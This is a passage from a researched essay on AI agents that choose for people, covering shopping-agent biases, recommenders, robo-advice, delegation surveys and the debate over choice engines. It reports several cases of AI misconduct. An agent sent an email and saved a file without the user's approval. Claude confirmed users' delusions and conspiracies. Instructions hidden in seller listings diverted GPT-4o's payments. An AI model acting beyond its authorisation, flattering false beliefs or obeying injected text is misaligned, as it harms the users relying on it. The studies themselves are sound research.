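Random positions carry no information about quality, so it is easier to call a model's reaction to them a mistake. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) shuffled eight products in two rows of four and asked models to choose one for a typical person. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards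 the right. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list.

Labels also affected the models' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to between 20% and 43%. The shop's label had this effect even though the shop also has things to sell. A seller can still gain by paying for a place in the top row, since the better position may outweigh the effect of the "Sponsored" tag.

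Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they note that position and shop endorsements influence people too. But some of their tests had a right answer for almost any shopper. When eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one in about 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. The models made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger.

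Sellers can also learn which descriptions make a model more likely to choose their product. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

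### Three search results or a hundred

The main attraction of a delegate is that it can search more widely than a person. Microsoft researchers tested this in an artificial market where AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with restaurants, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

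benefit = (value of the order if it meets every requirement, otherwise 0) − price

They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that buys the right one for $18 earns its customer $40 − $18 = $22. A $15 meal at a restaurant with no parking earns $0 − $15 = −$15.

With 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Total benefit fell least with GPT-4o, by 4.3%. It fell by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

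The optimizer's curse alone wouldn't cause this, since with normal errors a wider search still finds a better option on average. But that result assumes the system scores every option, and these agents didn't. Most contacted only a few restaurants, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they took it 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to be a bad one. The extra messages also give the model more text to keep track of. The researchers think better agents or a different market design might avoid the problem, so the result may not hold for every AI system that chooses from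 many options.

The agents did much better when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the highest possible benefit. This suggests that a language model could choose well for the traveller from a few holidays, but would need other software to narrow down the million first, and the result would depend heavily on that software.

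Some businesses in the market also invented awards and reviews, falsely claimed that rivals had food poisoning outbreaks, or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of this, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Yet both models took the first offer every time in some conditions, so an agent can resist fraud and still be bad at comparing prices.

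### Which findings have held up

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and again found that past choices predicted people's decisions slightly better than written instructions did. But GPT-5.4 wrote less useful descriptions of people than Claude had. The models also differed when they had both a person's instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A traveller who switched assistants might therefore get a different holiday from the same request.

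*A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, again found that AI shoppers strongly favoured options presented early. Different models reacted to sellers' cues in partly similar ways, and their reactions didn't simply match those of humans. This was a new experiment, so it supports the general finding about order but doesn't confirm any of the earlier figures.

The numbers on variety, persuasive lines and long lists of search results describe models from 2024 and 2025 and may be badly out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer simple mistakes, but that a single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Expecting a new model to have some position bias is therefore safer than guessing which one.

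### Copying a choice and doing someone good

Suppose a delegate matched its user's choices every time. It would be perfectly faithful to her, but it would also repeat her mistakes. Ellis and Huang's lotteries included a well-known puzzle, shown here with made-up prizes. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Standard theory rules this out. If v is how much she values each prize and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies

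v($30) > 0.8 × v($40)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × v($30) > 0.2 × v($40)

so she should take the 25% chance of $30. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal of this or a related kind. A delegate that learned the pattern would score well for fidelity. Whether it served her well depends on whether she made a mistake or simply cares about certainty, and her choices alone can't settle that.

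The same goes for variety. If an agent picks twelve thrillers for someone who would have picked six, she may be bored or delighted. Matz and colleagues didn't have anyone watch the films, so they can't say which. Bansal and colleagues could measure benefit only because they had invented the customers and decided what each meal was worth to them.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the same point about research on shopping agents: the product a model selects doesn't show how much a person gains from it. It also describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues that came closer to measuring this, in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. An AI that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books got many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. But when the researchers compared how many people would rather keep their book than take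 a dollar, they found no significant drop among those the AI had tried to persuade. This test is crude and could have missed a small loss, but it does at least measure how much people value the book after choosing it.

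## What use in the field and surveys show

Recommender systems chose films, songs and news for people long before AI assistants could buy anything, so researchers know much more about recommender systems than about assistants. Streaming and social media companies have detailed records of what people watched, heard and clicked. These records are better evidence of what people did than of whether they were better off.

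### Does a recommender narrow what people consume?

A 2020 study of the music service Spotify is often cited as evidence that recommendations narrow what people listen to. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, by Anderson and colleagues, measured how similar the songs each person played were to one another. People who relied more on recommendations listened to a narrower range of music, and people whose range widened over time came to rely on recommendations less. But people with narrow tastes may find recommendations more useful in the first place. In an experiment in the same study, recommendations did work better for them.

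Holtz and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* by assigning podcast recommendations at random. Some Spotify users saw podcasts chosen to fit the music they played, while others saw podcasts that were popular with people of a similar background. Personalisation raised podcast listening by about 29%. It made each person's podcasts about 12% less varied, but the podcasts of all listeners taken together about 6% more varied. This can happen if two listeners used to hear the same mix of hits, and now one gets only true crime and the other only football.

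Recommenders have improved since then. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Netflix's recommender on 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One stayed frozen, and the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. Subscribers with the updated version watched more and chose more of what they watched from recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones. According to the researchers, a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict who would like a less famous title. A better recommender needs less data to make that prediction, but obscure titles still have too few viewers to provide it.

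All the researchers worked at Netflix. They measured how viewing was spread over the catalogue, so their result is more comparable to the 6% rise at Spotify than to the 12% fall, and it doesn't show whether individual subscribers watched a wider variety. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates individual users with records from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. As these users relied more on recommendations, the music each one listened to became clearly more varied, while the variety of each one's Amazon purchases changed only slightly. Recommenders evidently don't necessarily narrow what people consume. The effect depends on the kind of product and on what people would have picked without the recommender.

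### What people click and what they say they want

Most recommenders learn from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives people what they say they want, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023 they asked about 800 Twitter users to judge tweets from two versions of their own feeds. Twitter's algorithm had ranked one version for engagement, and the other showed tweets from accounts the person followed, newest first.

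Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed.

Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and finding it appealing implied that clicks could mislead a recommender, and they seem to have done so in this product. The result covers one platform, which has changed a great deal since. Some people may also have described the reader they would like to be rather than the one they are. Their answers would still have some value on Frankfurt's account of autonomy, because a person who keeps reading angry tweets and wishes she didn't is a little like his reluctant addict.

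### Tastes found and tastes made

A viewer who watches a documentary that Netflix recommended might have watched it anyway, since Netflix recommends what it expects her to like. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of two million American users to try to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own tastes. The model predicted fairly well how viewing shifted in an experiment in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent.

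Zielnicki and colleagues asked why a Netflix user who gets a recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They attributed 51% of the difference to the user already being more likely to watch it, and 7% to the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. The remaining 42% came from targeting, because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix aims them at. They also estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended only what was popular. They deliberately avoid using these results to estimate how much users benefit.

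The method estimates how much a recommendation influenced a person's choice on a particular day, given their tastes at the time. It can't determine where those tastes came from, because the model infers them from the person's viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to produce.

More viewing data wouldn't solve this. In a made-up example, a service recommends Korean dramas to 100 people for a year, and by the end 60 of them watch them regularly. Perhaps all 60 would have enjoyed the dramas from the start, but most had never come across one. Or perhaps only 10 would have, and a year of trailers led the other 50 to like them. The viewing records would be the same in both cases.

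Even a randomised experiment couldn't show whether recommendations changed what people liked or introduced them to something they already would have liked. If 60 people who receive recommendations end up watching Korean dramas, compared with 10 in a similar group without them, the recommendations caused 50 more people to watch. Either explanation fits that result. Researchers would need other evidence, such as how much people enjoyed the first episode, when repetition could not yet have had much effect. This would help but not settle the question, because people often need time to discover that they like something.

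### Investors who hand over their portfolios

Researchers can measure the results of automated financial advice in money. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied customers of an Indian stockbroker that introduced software to suggest a better mix of shares. Customers who had owned fewer than five different shares spread their money more widely, took less risk and earned better returns. Customers who had owned more than ten traded more often, but their average returns didn't improve. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling shares that had risen and keeping those that had fallen.

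The people who adopted the software already had more money and better results than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups would have overstated its benefits. The researchers instead used a campaign in which the broker's staff phoned customers to promote the software. They compared customers who answered and adopted it with customers who missed the call. Missing a call is more a matter of chance than deciding to sign up, but the customers who answered and then adopted the software may still differ from those who missed the call.

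In *The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-Advising* (2024), Rossi and Utkus studied a large American service that combines software with human advisers. Its new clients had been investing for themselves. The service moved them out of individual shares and expensive funds into cheap funds that track the market, and they got better returns for the risk they took. Clients who had little experience, held a lot of cash or traded heavily gained the most.

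Another way to deal with selection is to study what happens when a service becomes available to more people. *Robo Advisers and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) examines an American company that cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. Middle-class investors joined in larger numbers, but poor people didn't. The paper estimates that those who joined became moderately better off, but this estimate comes from a model of how people value risk and return, so it is less direct than a record of profits.

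All three studies suggest that automated advice helps some people considerably, and the first two found the clearest gains among people who had been investing badly. But the advice consists largely of principles that suit nearly everyone, such as spreading risk and avoiding high fees, so the software needs little information about a client beyond how much risk she can bear. A holiday assistant depends much more on its estimate of what the user likes, so success with portfolios is weak evidence that it will choose good holidays.

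### A million and a half conversations

People also ask assistants about decisions whose results can't be measured as a return, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such conversations were weakening people's control over their lives. The study, which came partly from Anthropic, covered 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

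The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Someone who cares about a forest but is too busy to write to the council about a plan to clear it might ask an assistant to write for her. If the letter doesn't reflect her position, her action doesn't match her values, even though she understands the facts and still cares about the forest.

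A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the rating was mild if the user asked for direction on a minor matter but kept the decision, moderate if they handed over some significant decisions, and severe if they handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

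Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300. But at that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

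The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as expressions of regret. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and acted against their values in about 1 in 5,600. In one group of cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

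In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had rated Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users had come to believe something false. Anthropic also tested a model of the kind companies use to score answers during training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

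The method limits what these figures can show. Claude rated conversations with Claude, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still have confused moderate with severe. It also flagged some users as treating the assistant as their master when they had told the assistant to treat them as its master.

Even a more accurate classifier would have only a single conversation to work from, which doesn't show what the user did afterwards, what she would have done without Claude, or whether she later changed her mind. Nor does it show whether she had good reasons to hand over her decisions. Someone who has deliberately chosen not to choose, as Sunstein recommends for some decisions, might look much like someone who has lost confidence in her own judgement. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't bad in itself,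 and compare it with trusting a doctor. The rate of severe cases therefore measures how often the conditions for harm were present, and the count of visible regrets is probably too low.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in Claude, in who uses it, in what people are willing to confide, or in who leaves ratings.

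### What people would hand over

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly how much they want an AI to do, which transcripts leave unclear. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They wrote descriptions of 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

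Across all 2,601 answers, 16% were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount". The average answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, was highest for travel and lowest for mental health and emotional support. The table compares these two areas with personal finance.

| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it | Average (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
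| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |

People in this sample were unusually keen on AI. About 62% had a positive view of it, and 54% used language models at least once a day. By comparison, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The differences between areas are probably more reliable than the level for any one area, since each person answered for all nine areas.

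Trust was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted it to do more, as did those who expected to save money. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors. Privacy may still matter to people, because those who fear for their data may trust the AI less.

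The researchers also asked people to describe how they would want the AI to do the task. In two-thirds of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in about a quarter they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while a human keeps the final say. Some answers fit this well. For example, one person wanted to approve every appointment before the AI confirmed it. Yet people explicitly asked to review, approve or override something in only 8.8% of the answers, perhaps because they took it for granted that the AI would ask.

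### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. One task was to have the agent write to a professor, and OpenClaw sent the email without asking the students or showing it to them first.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. When they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Telling the agent to send an email evidently felt different from approving the text it wrote. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but thought it should still have waited for someone to check the text.

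Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. The email task is a slightly awkward example, because students also rated its result the least successful, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks. The planning task is a clearer one. The agent made a useful schedule, but 8 of the 20 students were surprised that it had also saved a file on the computer without telling them.

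The researchers suggest that people want control over actions that they can't undo and that others can see, more than over actions with high stakes. Checking a final assignment for submission had higher stakes than the email, but students were content to let the agent do it. However, the agent only checked the assignment and left the student to hand it in, which could also explain the difference. With 20 students from one department and a single email task, the study can't separate these explanations.

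### Eight per cent or nearly half

Surveys give very different figures for how many people would let an AI buy things for them. In November, IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026) reported European research by Signicat, a company that sells digital identity checks. In that research, 65% of consumers welcomed AI help with things like finding information and filling in forms, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them. Three days later, Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) described similar European findings, probably from the same survey, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

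The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 13,500 people in 15 European countries in May 2026. Its press release, *Jeder Zweite in Europa shoppt mit KI-Unterstützung*, reported that 56% already used AI for shopping, mostly to compare prices. In the United States, the research firm Gartner surveyed 322 consumers in January. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reported that about 3 in 10 would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, but far fewer would let it decide.

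The payments company Adyen got very different answers. The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* covers Adyen's survey of 2,000 British adults, and Forsal.pl's *Technologia asystenta AI pomaga w wyszukiwaniu informacji przy zakupach w internecie* covers the Polish results from the company's 2026 research.

| Survey | What the AI would do | Share who would accept it |
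|---|---|---|
| Signicat, Europe | Make a small, cheap purchase | 19% |
| Signicat, Europe | Make an expensive purchase | 8% |
| Deloitte, 15 European countries | Take over the purchase decision completely | 8% |
| Gartner, United States | Decide on purchases such as household supplies | At most 11% |
| Adyen, Britain | Shop and pay on the person's behalf | Almost half |
| Adyen, Poland | Handle the whole purchase by criteria that the person has set | 44% |

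Adyen may gain if shoppers seem ready for automated payments, and Signicat may gain if they seem worried about who is acting for them. But the wording alone could explain much of the gap. If the traveller tells her assistant to book a farmhouse by the sea for under €1,500, with free cancellation, she might accept Adyen's Polish offer because she has set the criteria. She might also turn down Deloitte's because she doesn't think she has handed over the decision completely.

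Deloitte's release is also inconsistent about the 8% figure, giving it first as a share of all consumers and later as a share of those who use AI. People don't always name approval as the condition that matters to them. When Signicat asked what would make people more comfortable with an AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose keeping the final approval.

### What shopping may be good for

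The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher think people stand to lose more than control. They make this case in a paper, *The End of Shopping*, which Consumer Law & Policy Blog presents in *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, and in shorter essays. In one essay, they argue that automated buying threatens the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase, the chance to express ethical and personal commitments, and the contact with other people that shopping brings.

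Bartholomew and Becher's first example of anticipation is daydreaming about a holiday one has booked. Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted AI to do more in travel than in any other area. They should have been reluctant to hand travel over if automation spoiled this pleasure and they knew it. Some travel tasks are routine, so this is weak evidence about holidays that people dream of. But the claim that automation spoils anticipation also has a gap, because the pleasure comes between choosing something and receiving it. A traveller who learns in March that her assistant has booked a farmhouse for June still has three months to look forward to it. People seem more likely to lose this pleasure when things arrive unannounced.

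A shopper can express her ethics through an agent by telling it to buy only fair-trade coffee, and it may follow that rule more strictly than she would when tired. But she has to think of the rule beforehand, and Ellis and Huang's participants left a good deal out of their instructions. None of the surveys asked directly about ethical buying. The closest evidence comes from Wheeler and colleagues, whose participants didn't want less automation for tasks that affected their long-term well-being or identity, after accounting for other factors. They wanted slightly less when they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.08 points less automation, a much weaker link than the one with trust.

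Of the concerns about AI choosing for people, the loss of human contact has the most support in the surveys. In Deloitte's survey, 30% named it as a reservation about AI shopping, nearly as many as the 32% who feared manipulation. Younger people may feel this less, since 39% of those aged 18 to 27 trusted AI tools and only 34% trusted shop staff. Using an agent instead of ordering online also removes little human contact. The concern is stronger for things meant for a particular person, such as the gifts that Bartholomew and Becher mention. People who regretted sending Claude's messages to those close to them had lost something similar, because the words were supposed to be their own.

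Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, add that shopping builds habits of judgement that spread through society. Their claim is close to Mill's argument about exercising one's faculties, and surveys of what people prefer can't test it. Such surveys can't test the value of anticipation either, since people may not notice that they enjoyed looking forward to things until they have stopped.

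### Where wishes, behaviour and benefit diverge

How much people want to hand over a task is a poor guide to how much they value the result. Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted the most automation in travel, but would typically pay only $5 for an automated travel task. They would pay $15 for help at work, where they wanted less automation. Perhaps they expect travel booking to be free, as it usually is, and consider an employer's time to be worth money.

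People's behavior can't settle whether AI shopping helps them either. Most users in Deloitte's survey were using it more often than before. In Adyen's survey, 53% of British users said it saved them time. Yet Gartner found that 62% of Americans who had used AI for a recent purchase said information from it had ended up wasting their time. The same person could truthfully give both answers, because AI can save time on some searches and waste it on others. None of these surveys checked whether people bought better things.

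In finance, the people who might benefit most from automated advice may be among the least likely to start using it. Inexperienced investors gained a great deal from such advice. But in nearly a fifth of answers about personal finance in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted AI to do none of the task, and people who hadn't used AI for a task wanted less of it. Nobody has shown that the reluctant people are the ones who would gain. If they are, offering advice only to people who ask would leave out many who would benefit. But pressing advice on everyone would also reach people who already own many different shares, and in the Indian study such customers traded more without earning better returns on average.

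The social media and Claude studies show the opposite problem, in which people take up something that may harm them. Twitter users engaged with political tweets that they said they didn't want, so asking them was enough to reveal the conflict. Asking wouldn't have revealed the problem for the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies against them. They wanted Claude to confirm their suspicions, they acted on its answers by ending relationships or confronting people, and most still believed in the conspiracy when the conversation ended. Only someone who knew whether the conspiracy was real could have told that Claude had served them badly.

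## Designs that leave the decision with the person

One safeguard is to leave the decision with the person, because neither people's behaviour nor their stated wishes reliably show whether a system has chosen well for them. The person can then catch some of the system's mistakes and keep practising their own judgement. But having the final say makes little difference if the system presents the options so that only one seems sensible. Philosophers, lawyers and designers disagree about how to prevent that.

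### Choice engines

A choice engine asks a person about herself and what she wants, then recommends one or more options. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, gives the example of a buyer who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has at least eight hours of battery life. By this definition, nearly every shopping assistant is a choice engine. Sunstein has in mind a more ambitious kind, which would correct for people's ignorance and biases and which the law would authorise or even require.

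Sunstein focuses on present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later consequences. People with this bias harm their future selves, and economists call these harms internalities. In a study he cites, Gillingham and colleagues found that car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4% a year, the same weight as 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. Someone who reasons this way would refuse to pay $500 more for a car that saves her $1,000 in fuel, because she values the saving at $390 at most. A choice engine could show her the total cost of each car over ten years, or mark one car as the best for her.

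Other studies that Sunstein cites found that car buyers respond to petrol prices, and that telling people more about fuel economy doesn't change which cars they buy. Some buyers may therefore understand the fuel costs but care more about size or comfort. An engine that assumed everyone was present-biased would give those people bad advice.

Sunstein wants AI mainly because it could avoid this problem by treating people differently. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a larger effect on people without self-control problems than on people who have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning leads a woman who drinks moderately to give up four cans a month that she enjoyed, while a man who badly wants to cut down gives up one. The average drop of 2.5 cans looks like a success, but most of it comes from the woman, who didn't need help. In one study, the average person would have paid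 about a dollar to avoid seeing such warnings. An AI that knew who wanted help could warn only the man.

A personalised default preselects an option based on what is known about a person, who can still change it. Many American employers automatically enrol their staff in a retirement plan and let them opt out. Sunstein suggests that employers choose the default plan using what they know about each employee, since a plan that suits someone in her thirties may not suit someone in her sixties. A travel assistant could preselect the refundable rate for a traveller who has twice lost money by cancelling.

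A traveller who wants a cheap, non-refundable room would usually be free to refuse an engine's suggestion, but engines can make refusing easier or harder. The table applies Sunstein's degrees of paternalism to her case.

| Degree of paternalism | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| None | Lists both rates and explains the difference |
| Mild | Recommends or preselects the refundable rate |
| Moderate | Asks whether she is sure and makes her click through several warnings |
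| High | Refuses to book the non-refundable room, or makes booking it extremely difficult |

Sunstein wants to preserve a high degree of free choice because people care about different things. But he treats this as a presumption that can be overridden by strong evidence that people are seriously harming themselves, so his argument doesn't give users an absolute right to refuse.

Sunstein would also let engines count harm to others. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, the engine would add $50 to the price of a flight that emits half a tonne when ranking it. This could make the traveller's own holiday worse for the benefit of others, so it needs a different justification from correcting her mistakes. Among other things, Sunstein suggests showing her the ranking with and without these costs, so that she can see what the engine has added.

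Sunstein warns that a choice engine that knows only a person's age and income may be as crude as one label for everyone, and that AI has biases of its own. The companies that build these engines may also want to exploit people's mistakes. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it suggested, among other things, putting a slightly more expensive but less attractive car beside it as a decoy. He wants the law to restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another option.

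The evidence he cites suggests that some people misjudge future costs and that uniform remedies often fail to reach those people, but he reports no trial of a choice engine. He asked ChatGPT which large dog he should get and was pleased with the answer, but he already knew a lot about dogs. The studies of automated financial advice come closer to testing one, though most of that advice would suit nearly anyone.

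In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects the proposal to Mill and Hayek, who defended free choice partly because people know their own circumstances best. He argues that choice engines can correct people's mistakes while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity, and could even make them freer.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Brendan McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI. In the institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he replies to Sunstein and argues that choice engines are most dangerous when they work well. An engine steers a person towards what she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, but someone has to decide which of her wants are biases, and McCord thinks the engine inevitably does.

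Suppose the traveller spends €200 on dinner on the last night of every holiday. An engine might classify this as a lapse of self-control and start booking her hotels with dinner included, but she might think the dinner is the best part of the trip. Her bank statements can't show which is right. If she accepts the engine's plan, she may come to see her old self as extravagant and feel that she has become more sensible. McCord calls this constitutional drift, in which a person gets her priorities from the system but experiences the change as self-improvement.

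McCord also extends Mill's argument about exercising judgement to describe a feedback loop. The engine chooses better than the person, so she defers to it. Her judgement weakens from disuse, and the gap between them grows, which gives her more reason to defer. She can still refuse its advice, but she becomes less able to tell when she should, and a dishonest engine could exploit her more easily. McCord expects the harm to be unequal, because people with strong habits of deliberation would go on using engines as tools while others let the engines judge for them.

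Sunstein can answer part of the argument about bias, because some mistakes don't depend on anyone's values. If two pension funds are identical except for their fees, the one with higher fees is worse for every saver. He also proposes engines that ask people what they care about, so the traveller could tell hers to leave the dinner alone. If she had complained about the bill every year, she would have judged the dinner a lapse herself.

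Sunstein has more difficulty defending the idea that present bias is a bias, because it assumes that a person ought to add up the well-being of all her future selves. He accepts this assumption while recognising that it raises a philosophical question. Someone who would rather have a splendid holiday at thirty than a slightly larger pension at seventy might reject it. The economist Robert Sugden made a related complaint about *Nudge*, which Sunstein wrote with Richard Thaler. He argued that they switch between two interpretations of "better off, as judged by themselves", and that their case would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. The same difficulty arises when an engine is used to choose the dinner, since the traveller may judge it differently at the restaurant, back home, and after someone has "corrected" her.

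*Forcing people to choose is paternalistic* partly answers McCord's point about the feedback loop. Sunstein argues there that making people choose can use up their limited attention. Someone who delegates her choice of insurance may therefore think harder about her career. His proposal is also compatible with using the engine now and then, whereas McCord imagines someone who consults it about every significant choice for a decade. But Sunstein protects autonomy through the right to refuse, which is of little use to someone who can no longer judge when to use it.

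McCord's loop occurs only if people's judgement fades as they defer. Suppose the traveller chooses well 70% of the time and the engine 75%. If her rate falls by two percentage points for every year she defers, the engine's lead grows from 5 points to 15 in five years. If her judgement doesn't fade, the lead stays at 5.

The studies McCord cites don't establish that an existing skill fades. The Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot were learning something new, so their lower exam scores don't show a loss of existing skill. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. McCord writes that the programmers believed they were 24% faster, but that was their forecast before they started, and their estimate afterwards was 20%. The study shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but it didn't test whether they had become worse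 at programming. A third study, by Fernandes and colleagues, linked greater knowledge of AI to less accurate self-assessment, which doesn't show a decline over time either.

McCord gives no data for his other predictions, that people's wants will almost completely converge with the engine's model of them and that the harm will be unequal. But the programmers' mistake supports part of his case, because people who can't tell how well a system is serving them can't rely on their own impressions to decide when to refuse its advice.

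### Questions instead of nudges

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) shares many of McCord's worries but also proposes an alternative design. Grants from the Cosmos Institute supported his work on the paper. He accepts that people face too many decisions to manage without defaults, but he objects to AI that gives each person different nudges across most areas of life.

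A nudge changes what people do without changing their options. When a health agency puts the same warning on every can, people can discuss it and object to it together, but they have no such shared experience when everyone gets different nudges. Koralus thinks a general notice that an assistant may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He also questions whether anyone would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. A smoker trying to quit might, but he would presumably want to set the warnings himself.

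Koralus mentions a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues that corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and found no evidence that nudges work. This finding is hard to reconcile with his fear that AI-powered nudges could lead to a kind of soft totalitarianism. If he is right to be afraid, personalised nudges must work much better than ordinary ones.

Koralus's alternative is an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. It aims to help the user reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by their own standards, after considering any of the relevant questions. Koralus imagines someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. If he thought about it longer, he would probably order the same thing. Then the delivery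 app shows him a banner about what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out. The banner hasn't removed any options, but it has led him to a choice he wouldn't stand by if he thought it over.

A good question, by contrast, prompts the person to consider what matters to her. Suppose the traveller is about to book the harbour room, and the assistant asks whether she sleeps with the windows open, since the bar below closes at two. She may switch to the farmhouse, or she may say that she always wears earplugs and keep the room. Either outcome is a success if she has considered what matters to her, whereas a nudge towards the farmhouse would succeed only if she switched.

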